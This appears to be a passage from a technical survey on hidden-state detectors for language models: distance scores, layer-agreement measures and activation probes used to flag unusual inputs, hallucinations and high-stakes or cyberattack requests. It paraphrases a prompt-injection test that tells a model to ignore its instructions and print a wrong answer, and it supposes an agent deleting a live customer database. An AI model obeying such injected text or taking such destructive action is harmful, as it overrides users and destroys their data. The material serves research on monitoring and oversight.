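Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used a large collection of web text as the background. Suppose a news summariser receives a garbled page that lies 30 units from its news articles and 29 from the web text, and a recipe that lies 25 from the news and 10 from the web text. The plain distance from the news ranks the garbled page as stranger. Subtracting the distance from the web text gives a relative distance of 1 for the garbled page and 15 for the recipe, which correctly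 identifies the recipe as normal text that doesn't belong in this task. The drawback is that inputs far from both the news and the web text can receive low scores, and somebody supervising an agent might well want to know about those inputs.

The reference vectors also may not form a single oval cloud. If half of them cluster around (−3, 0) and half around (3, 0), the Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the mean, (0, 0), where there are no reference vectors. The distance to the $k$-th nearest reference vector makes no assumption about shape. In this example, it is about 3 at (0, 0) and close to zero inside either cluster. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single stray reference vector from giving the points around it a small distance. Unlike DkNN, this score ignores the neighbours' labels, so it also works for models that write free text. But it still requires storing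 the reference vectors and searching through them, and plain distance gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most.

Robust density estimation uses the Mahalanobis formula but fits the mean and covariance differently. It first applies a nonlinear version of PCA, then estimates both from the most tightly packed part of the reference set, so that outliers have little influence.

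The remaining repair concerns tokens. Most of these scores use the average of a text's token vectors, and averaging can hide an anomaly, as in the toy case where ordinary and strange texts both average to about (0, 0). Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to avoid this. They write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions $w_j$, as in the derivation above, and replace the plain average with a weighted one that differs for each direction:

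$$d^2(Z,\tilde Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^\top Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j) - w_j^\top \tilde Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta \tilde Z^\top w_j)\right)^2$$

The columns of $Z$ are the token vectors of the new text, and the columns of $\tilde Z$ are the token vectors of the whole reference set. The softmax gives more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$, and $\beta$ controls how much more. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

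The toy case uses one direction, $w = (1, 1)$, and $\beta = 1$. An ordinary text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose dot products with $w$ are 2 and −2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. The reference set has the same kinds of token and the same average, so the distance is 0. A strange text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both dot products are 0, so the weighted average is 0 and the squared distance is $1.93^2$, or about 3.7.

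AP-OOD learns its directions by minimizing the distances of reference texts, with a penalty that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. It can also learn from a few examples of unwanted inputs.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these scores on the summariser trained on BBC articles, using foreign documents from four sources. They took hidden states from either the part of the model that reads the article or the part that writes the summary. They also tested Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map the reference vectors close to a central point and scores new vectors by their distance from it. The table gives averages over the four sources, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary documents.

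| Score | Reading: AUROC | Reading: caught | Writing: AUROC | Writing: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 60% | 0.86 | 58% |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 0.80 | 39% | 0.88 | 61% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 72% | 0.88 | 68% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 95% | 0.96 | 84% |

Dropping the Gaussian assumption helped slightly on the writing side and hurt on the reading side. Changing how the tokens are combined, as AP-OOD does, made far more difference, especially for documents that resemble the reference set. Using the reading-side states, the Mahalanobis distance caught only 8% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the nearest-neighbour distance under 1%, while AP-OOD caught 87%. But AP-OOD isn't a general solution, since it caught only 30% of out-of-distribution inputs on an English-to-French translation task, compared with 23% for the previous best method.

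### Familiar answers can be false

A user might hope that distance also reveals when an answer is wrong. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by the evidence a model should rely on. They used three fairly old and small models, Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, because humans had already annotated these models' answers to one of the tasks.

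In that task, RAGTruth, the models worked from a supplied document, and annotators marked claims that the document didn't support. The other three tasks supplied no document, and a larger model judged the answers. PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions, and LongWiki asks for long answers. NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, and the right response is to say so. Each task had about 2,000 test cases and 1,000 training cases for fitting the distance scores. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

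| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

None of the 46 measures was reliable everywhere, but the distance scores were among the worst. Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each finished in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that these scores measure familiarity, not confidence in an answer. The model produced the false answers in the same way as the true ones, so there is no reason to expect the false answers to have unusual hidden states.

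That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but several of the figures are well below it, so false answers tended to lie closer to the mean than true ones. The reference set may partly explain this. When asked about invented things, the models treated them as real in 83% to 96% of test cases. If they did so about as often in the training cases, most of the reference answers were fabrications and correct refusals were unusual. This fits the results for Mistral (0.26) and the smaller Llama (0.18), but not the larger Llama, for which the three-model average implies about 0.6. Users couldn't simply reverse the score, because the right direction differs between models and finding it requires answers already marked true or false.

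The scores also appear to have fitted the data poorly. Agnimo and colleagues tried a combined measure that averages the percentiles of an answer's perplexity and Mahalanobis distance relative to the training answers. On all four tasks, its average AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if nearly every test answer were farther from the mean than nearly every training answer, since their distance percentiles would then all be close to 100%. Fitting a covariance in 4,096 or more dimensions to 1,000 answers would be expected to produce this pattern. So the study is good evidence against using these scores with default settings to detect hallucinations, but weaker evidence about what a well-fitted distance could do.

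The Mahalanobis formula can still help predict errors when fitted to answers marked right or wrong, as in Xu and colleagues' abstention method.

### Unusual inputs and unusual vectors

Novelty detectors are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than hallucinations, so it is fairer to test them on novelty. Li and colleagues argue that they measure the wrong thing even for that purpose. A distance score measures whether an input produces unusual hidden states, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector can therefore miss a foreign input that produces ordinary hidden states, or flag an ordinary input that produces unusual ones.

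When a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. If a dog and a cat produce the same vector, any score computed only from that vector will be the same for both.

To estimate how much error of this kind exists in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of familiar and foreign images, using labels that a novelty detector would not have. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a classifier with curved boundaries might separate some of the remaining cases. The error fell only slowly as models grew. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories, it was still over 5% for the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on images from across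 the internet.

Adding the network's output scores to a distance measure doesn't reliably improve detection. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on striped textures as on ordinary photographs, and detectors based on their outputs did no better than chance on the stripes. Methods that combine distance with output scores did better on textures in general but had no clear advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

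The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs because most directions in a hidden state are irrelevant to any given kind of novelty. Along each direction, a familiar vector has an average squared deviation of 1 in units of variance, so with 4,096 dimensions its squared distance is typically about 4,096. If the vectors are Gaussian, this total has a standard deviation of about 90 across familiar vectors. An input that is ordinary in every direction except one, where it is five standard deviations out, adds only about 25 to the total. That deviation would be obvious if measured along that direction alone, but it is too small to stand out from the normal variation in the total.

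Li and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant directions by using the foreign images to choose the most useful ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and photographs of wildlife, so choosing them requires knowing what sort of novelty to expect. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. It improved detection for older convolutional networks, but for newer vision transformers it made little or no difference and sometimes made detection worse.

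A better description of the training data doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance fitted to an ImageNet network's features with the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, even though the description of the familiar data got worse. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance. Whether scaling distances by the spread of the training data helps seems to depend on the network and on the foreign data.

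Even a perfect description of the training data would not determine which differences from it matter. Suppose half the photographs in a training set show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds, with each breed equally common within its half. A model that has learned the breeds perfectly will rate each dog breed as 100 times rarer than each cat breed. These ratings are accurate, but useless for detecting photographs of things other than cats and dogs.

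### Why unusual processing might still matter

The best reply is that an overseer may care less about where an input came from than about how the network processes it. Li and colleagues say that a medical classifier should cope with images from a new hospital instead of just flagging them. Suppose its early layers turn the new images into familiar vectors. The later layers receive only those vectors, so they will behave as they did in testing, and a low distance score is correct. If the vectors are unusual, the later layers are working on something that nobody has tested, and an overseer might want to know this even if the image came from the usual hospital. On this view, what Li and colleagues call "atypical model representations" are worth detecting in their own right.

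But this doesn't help with the dog, which the network processes like a cat and wrongly calls a cat. Familiar processing makes familiar behaviour likely, but that behaviour may not suit the input. An agent that mistakes a live customer database for the test copy it usually works on could have ordinary hidden states while it deletes the records.

The reply also doesn't specify which unusual hidden states deserve attention. Switching to Portuguese or a rare file format might move a hidden state further than switching from honest to deceptive work. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with jailbreaks, because closeness to harmful instructions doesn't prove that a response is harmful. When their distance score stays high for several tokens, the system pauses and a language model reads the text before deciding whether to block it.

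Only testing can show whether unusual processing is associated with failure, and the answer may differ between tasks. For an agent, the test would require a log of past sessions that records the distance at each step and whether each session went wrong.

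## Agreement between a model's layers

Distance scores measure how unusual a hidden state is. Other detectors follow the hidden state from layer to layer and treat instability, such as a late change of answer, as a sign of error. Some need neither labelled failures nor a reference set, because they only compare different layers' outputs for a single input. But they work only if stable answers are usually right and unstable ones usually wrong.

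### A provisional answer from every layer

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to the vector it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the logit lens can convert it into a provisional next-token prediction at any layer, as if the model had skipped its remaining updates.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives three examples from a model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the model's top prediction from layer 0 onward. In another example, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 10. In a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11.

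*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) measures reversals by computing the cosine similarity between successive layer-to-layer changes in the predicted probabilities. Suppose the probabilities of "planet" and "moon" go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.8) over three successive layers. The changes are (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions, so the similarity is −1. The paper treats clearly negative values as a sign of hallucination.

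### Prediction depth

For image classifiers, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, gave "settling" a precise definition. They attach nearest-neighbour classifiers to the input, to a series of layers and to the output. Each one finds the 30 training images closest to the new image at that point and returns their most common label, $c_\ell(x)$. If the network's final answer is $f(x)$, the prediction depth is the first layer from which all the neighbour classifiers match it:

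$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : c_j(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } j \geq \ell\}$$

In the earlier example of the smudged digit, the most common label among the neighbours was "3" at layers 1 and 2, and "8" at layer 3. If the network answers "8", the prediction depth is 3. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors counts the disagreeing labels across all layers, while prediction depth records only where the disagreement stops.

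Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of each dataset and examined their predictions on the held-out images. Predictions with a small depth were more often correct, and the networks agreed on them more often. This supports the idea that early settling is a sign that a prediction is correct, at least on average.

Two kinds of bird photographs were exceptions. The networks' early layers misclassified birds in flight against a blue background as airplanes, and the later layers nearly always kept that answer. For other bird photographs, such as those of ostriches, the early layers placed the image in the right class and the later layers moved it to a wrong one. On the 100 most extreme images of this second kind, the neighbour classifier at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%.

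A deployed detector couldn't use this gap directly, because finding the 100 images required their true labels. Baldock and colleagues found them by comparing each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out, and measuring depth this way requires the label. The selection also favours the early layers, because a low depth in training means that the image's neighbours in those layers already supported the true label.

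### The tuned lens and its anomaly detector

The logit lens assumes that early layers arrange information the same way as the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that they may arrange it very differently. For example, in the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

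$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, and leaves the model unchanged. It uses no information about which answers are true, so the tuned lens estimates the model's final output whether or not that output is correct.

Belrose and colleagues expected strange inputs to produce strange trajectories, the sequences of provisional predictions from a model's first layer to its last. They gave the model Pythia-12B nine sets of questions, with and without an extra sentence telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. The extra sentence is a simple prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in the text a model reads.

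For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer and joined them into one vector. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to vectors from normal prompts only. The table gives the AUROC of the local outlier factor, the detector that did better on most tasks. It flags points that have fewer points close by than their neighbours do. The last column is for a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance at one middle layer.

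| Questions | Accuracy without and with the attack | Trajectory detector | Distance at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1%, 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3%, 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3%, 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7%, 6.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9%, 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5%, 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8%, 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40, 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
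| SciQ | 95.5%, 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The trajectory detector was near-perfect on five tasks, but the anomaly in all of them was the same blunt sentence added to otherwise uniform prompts. The one-layer distance did equally well there, so detecting this anomaly didn't require comparing layers. The experiment had no harmless prompts with an unusual sentence added, so it can't show whether the detector responded to the attack or would have flagged any odd addition. The attack also usually changed the model's answer, which would be expected to change the trajectory, whereas a model that makes a mistake on an ordinary question may have a normal trajectory.

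### Disagreement among the middle layers

A third approach compares the hidden states directly, without decoding them. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (*Listen to the Layers*, 2026) start from earlier evidence that language models retrieve facts mainly in their middle layers. They reason that a model's hidden states in those layers should be stable when it recalls a fact successfully.

For a span of text $S$, they average the tokens' hidden states at each layer $j$ to get a vector $H_{S,j}$. They then add up the cosine distances between consecutive layers:

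$$D(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\left(1 - \cos(H_{S,j}, H_{S,j+1})\right)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last of the $N$ middle layers, which are layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model. Another version compares each middle layer with the final one.

Their method, CoCoA, uses this score to choose between wordings. When several next tokens are plausible, it continues each one into a short span and selects the span with the highest value of

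$$\log p(S)\left[1 + \alpha D(S)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the disagreement. (This is the variant that generally did better.) Suppose one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3, and another has −2.2 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ their scores are −2.6 and −2.42, so CoCoA picks the less probable but more stable span.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested CoCoA on TruthfulQA and used another language model to grade the answers. The results are for Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

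| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.0% | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| CoCoA without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$) | 76.3% | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| CoCoA with the penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 80.0% | 62.8% | 50.2% |

Most of the gain in truthfulness came from choosing between whole spans instead of single tokens. The disagreement penalty added just under 4 percentage points to truthfulness and about 7 to informativeness. The benefit varied between models, and with Mistral-7B the share of truthful answers fell from 72.8% to 71.9%.

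These results don't establish that the score would work as an alarm. CoCoA compares candidate answers to the same question, so it doesn't matter if some subjects produce more movement between layers than others. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have to compare scores across different questions, where these differences between subjects could obscure the signal.

### What each module adds

Each layer's update combines the output of its attention module with that of its feed-forward module, which adds information stored in the weights. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a score that measures which module dominates the update. They compute it for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ in three steps.

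1. Average the attention scores over the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel. This gives a distribution $\text{Attn}_i^\ell$, showing how strongly the token draws on each token in the context.
2. Take the change in the hidden state, $\Delta x_i^\ell = x_i^\ell - x_i^{\ell-1}$, and measure how far it points towards the hidden state of each context token. A softmax turns these lengths into a second distribution, $\text{Proj}_i^\ell$.
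3. Measure how much the two distributions differ, using only the tokens with the highest attention scores:

$$\text{ICR}_i^\ell = \text{JSD}(\text{Proj}_i^\ell, \text{Attn}_i^\ell)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the formula is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

The ICR score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, if the logarithms are in base 2. A low score suggests that attention drove the update, and a high score suggests that the feed-forward module contributed more. Neither score is a fault in itself. In Qwen2.5, the average score follows a similar curve on four datasets, peaking around layers 10 to 15.

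On HaluEval, a collection of answers with and without hallucinations, the score from the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.77. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small classifier, the ICR Probe, on the scores from all layers, averaged over tokens. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four datasets, and it beat a probe trained directly on hidden states in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, AUROC fell by 8.6% on average, compared with 10.2% for the hidden-state probe.

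The ICR Probe kept most of its signal in a test that removed the comparison with attention, although its name suggests that the contribution of each module is what matters. The test replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution, so that the score measured only how concentrated the update was. On the model Gemma-2, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full score, so comparing the update with attention did help. The probe also needs answers marked right or wrong to learn which patterns go with errors.

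### Does instability mean error?

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to track the probability of the eventual answer across the layers of five models, on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. On average, this probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. After the jump it was lower for wrong answers, but the output probability already contains that information.

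They also correlated prediction depth with error. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive, but none reaches 0.5 and about two-thirds are below 0.3. (Their text instead gives 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.) Predictions that settle in later layers therefore tend to be wrong more often, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance, far too little to judge individual answers.

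In longer reasoning, it can even be a good sign when a model's prediction settles only in the late layers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare each layer's prediction with the final one and find the first layer at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.5 or less. They call a token "deep-thinking" if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of layers. They gave hard mathematics and science questions to eight versions of reasoning models, sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and correlated that share with accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 cases.

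That figure overstates how much the measure reveals about a single answer, because averaging within five groups removes most of the individual variation. The measure may also partly reflect an answer's content. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while tokens that followed an equals sign settled late, so an answer with more calculation could score higher. Still, a detector that flagged every late-settling prediction would flag some of the models' best answers.

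A late change can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as in the ostrich example. *Darkness Visible* tracked its 12-layer model's predictions across 204,800 tokens of text. The correct next token ranked first at some point for 47% of them, but at the end for only 39%. Some of the earlier correct predictions were probably luck, since each token had 13 chances. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the same kind of loss when models count the characters in a word, using the logit lens to trace the layer where the correct answer is suppressed.

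Some errors appear only in the late layers, without any reversal. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a 32-layer model compared two numbers correctly when the prompt was simple but not when it had a question-and-answer format. The two runs looked alike until layer 25, where the probability of the correct answer's first token rose to 22.2% in the successful run but was 0.3% in the failed run, which continued to hedge. A monitor of the earlier layers would have missed the error.

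Wrong answers that are stable across the layers are the worst case for these detectors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago in text, and the same association produces the correct answer when the question is where he studied. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

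In Llama-3-8B, associated errors and correct answers depended on the same parts of the network at the same layers. Tests that blocked attention were partly bound to show this, because Cheang and colleagues had sorted the answers by the same method, but disturbing the hidden states directly gave similar results. Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other wrong answers. Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors for the most popular subjects and about 1% for the most obscure. A detector of this kind is therefore weakest on familiar subjects, where users may be least inclined to check.

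### Probes that agree on one dataset and fail on another

In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) calls an error "entrenched" when a model gives the same wrong answer each time and assigns it a high probability. Unanswerable questions produced many such errors. Llama-3-8B invented answers to 92.8% of 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset.

Chauhan trained probes to distinguish Llama's right answers from its wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, using the hidden state at the last token of each answer. The same probes then scored Llama's answers to SelfAware. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

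| Layer | TriviaQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

All four probes were moderately good on trivia, but on SelfAware they did little better than chance overall. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.73. The intervals are wide because only 36 of Llama's SelfAware responses counted as correct.

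Part of the drop may come from a change in what "correct" means. On TriviaQA it means stating the right fact, but on an unanswerable question it means not making one up. A probe that had learned to recognise successful recall would be little help on unanswerable questions, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that hidden states mainly reflect recall. But an agent in an unfamiliar situation faces much the same change, so the poor transfer matters in practice.

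The TriviaQA scores also did not predict which layer would transfer. Layer 32 had the best score on TriviaQA and the worst on SelfAware. Other studies differ on which layers are most informative. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found the clearest difference between hallucinated and sound predictions at the final layer, while Wang (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, cites recent studies in which intermediate layers had the stronger signal.

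### Why agreeing layers add little evidence

If 32 layers all point to the same answer, they count as 32 separate confirmations only if their errors are independent. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and each of three independent tests identifies them correctly 70% of the time. If all three indicate that an answer is right, the odds that it is right are $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the second and third tests just copy the first, the probability remains 70%.

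A model's layers are more like copies of one another than independent predictors. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives from the previous one, so an early mistake stays in the vector unless a later update removes it. All the layers were also trained on the same data and process the same input. Belrose and colleagues found that a correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which shows that neighbouring hidden states are similar. Training the tuned lens also adds some agreement, because it pulls every layer's prediction towards the final output.

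The effect of this dependence is easy to calculate. If $n$ readings each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With 32 independent readings, averaging would cut the variance by 97%. With a correlation of 0.9, it cuts the variance by less than 10%.

Using several layers can still help, because they may contain different information. Lee and colleagues improved their Mahalanobis detector by weighting scores from every layer, and the ICR Probe also combines all layers. But both methods had to learn how to combine the layers, and neither simply counts how many layers agree.

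A separately trained model gives a more independent second opinion. Chauhan argues that this is the only method using outputs alone that can detect entrenched errors. But when GPT-4o judged Llama's answers to the unanswerable questions, its AUROC was only 0.58, probably because it couldn't answer those questions either.

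## Probes for high-stakes situations

The detectors described so far are unlikely to flag the nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, because the question is familiar and the model answers it correctly. A probe can be trained to flag it, because people can label examples in which a mistake would do serious harm.

### Training a probe

The developer collects texts, labels each one $y = 1$ (high-stakes) or $y = 0$ (low-stakes), runs them through the language model and stores the hidden states at one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight vector $\theta$ and an offset $b$, and turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability:

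$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Logistic regression trains the probe by adjusting $\theta$ and $b$ to reduce the average of $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model's own weights stay fixed. A simpler method sets $\theta$ to the mean high-stakes vector minus the mean low-stakes vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that logistic regression detected high-stakes texts better.

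The Mahalanobis distance can miss one informative direction among thousands of irrelevant ones. Training a probe on labels avoids this problem because the probe learns a single direction $\theta$ and measures the hidden state only along it. The probe therefore ignores any change at right angles to $\theta$, however strange.

### Combining the tokens

The model produces one hidden state per token, so the probe also needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one. We can illustrate this with invented scores $z_s = \theta^\top h_s$ for the sentence "The emergency exit was painted blue". The offset is zero, so a pooled score above 0 means high-stakes.

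| | The | emergency | exit | was | painted | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Attention score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Four common rules disagree about this sentence:

| Rule | Weight of each token | Pooled score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Equal | −0.17 | Low |
| Maximum | All on the highest score | 4.00 | High |
| Softmax | Proportional to $e^{z_s/5}$ | 0.76 | High |
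| Attention | Proportional to $e^{\text{attention score}}$ | −0.73 | Low |

Softmax pooling gives extra weight to tokens that score high. The 5 is a temperature, and a higher temperature brings the result closer to the mean. Attention pooling learns a second weight vector that sets how much each token counts, so a token can score high and still contribute little. In practice each rule would be trained with its own weights, so the token scores would also differ.

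A probe can also use only the last token, since attention has already added information from the earlier text to its hidden state. But *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos break probes that depend on a single position. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so taking the hidden state slightly later fixes much of the problem.

### The high-stakes study

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. GPT-4o labelled the texts, rating the stakes of each from 1 to 10 along with its own confidence. The researchers discarded texts with low confidence or a rating from 4 to 7.

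GPT-4o also wrote the training data, about 8,000 texts. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same domain and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste into the sea, and another teacher tries to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. The messages varied in tone, length and style, and were in English, French, German or Hindi. Telltale words had made the stakes too obvious in early versions, so the researchers removed the texts where these words were most prominent. A classifier that only counted words still classified 88.9% of the training data correctly.

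The test data came from six existing collections: conversations about harmful requests, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. Half of the texts in each test set were high-stakes. The researchers checked 20 texts per collection by hand and agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's high-or-low labels, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 78%.

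The probes used hidden states from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, and using the last token alone worked poorly. The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on the six realistic sets. The table compares this probe with language models prompted to judge the stakes. The paper gives inconsistent figures for two of those models.

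| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Prompted Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 or 0.970 |

The probe also beat fine-tuned monitors with about 1 billion parameters. It roughly matched medium-sized monitors, beating a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B but not a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and did worse than the large ones. As few as 32 labelled texts from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

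The attention probe's great advantage is that it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the operations needed to produce the hidden states, which is fair if the monitored model has to compute them anyway to write its reply.

The AUROC probably overstates how well every monitor in the table would do on real traffic, because the researchers removed ambiguous texts, which real traffic would contain. Monitors also score higher when they agree with GPT-4o, which labelled both the training and the test data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts.

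### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor

In a cascade, a probe that takes little compute checks every text and passes the doubtful ones to a monitor that takes more. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the $k$% of texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and monitor's scores for those texts. With $k = 40$, this takes about 40% of the compute needed to run the monitor on every text, and a cascade with the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as running that model on every text. Some cascades beat the probe alone even though their monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the probe and monitor make different mistakes. No cascade improved on the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

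Choosing texts near the median makes sense when half of them are high-stakes. In traffic where only one text in a hundred is high-stakes, the median text would be plainly harmless, and there would be little point in the monitor checking it. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this rule for deployment.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds instead. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a probe score $f_p$,

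$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f_p \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{the monitor's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } f_p \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$
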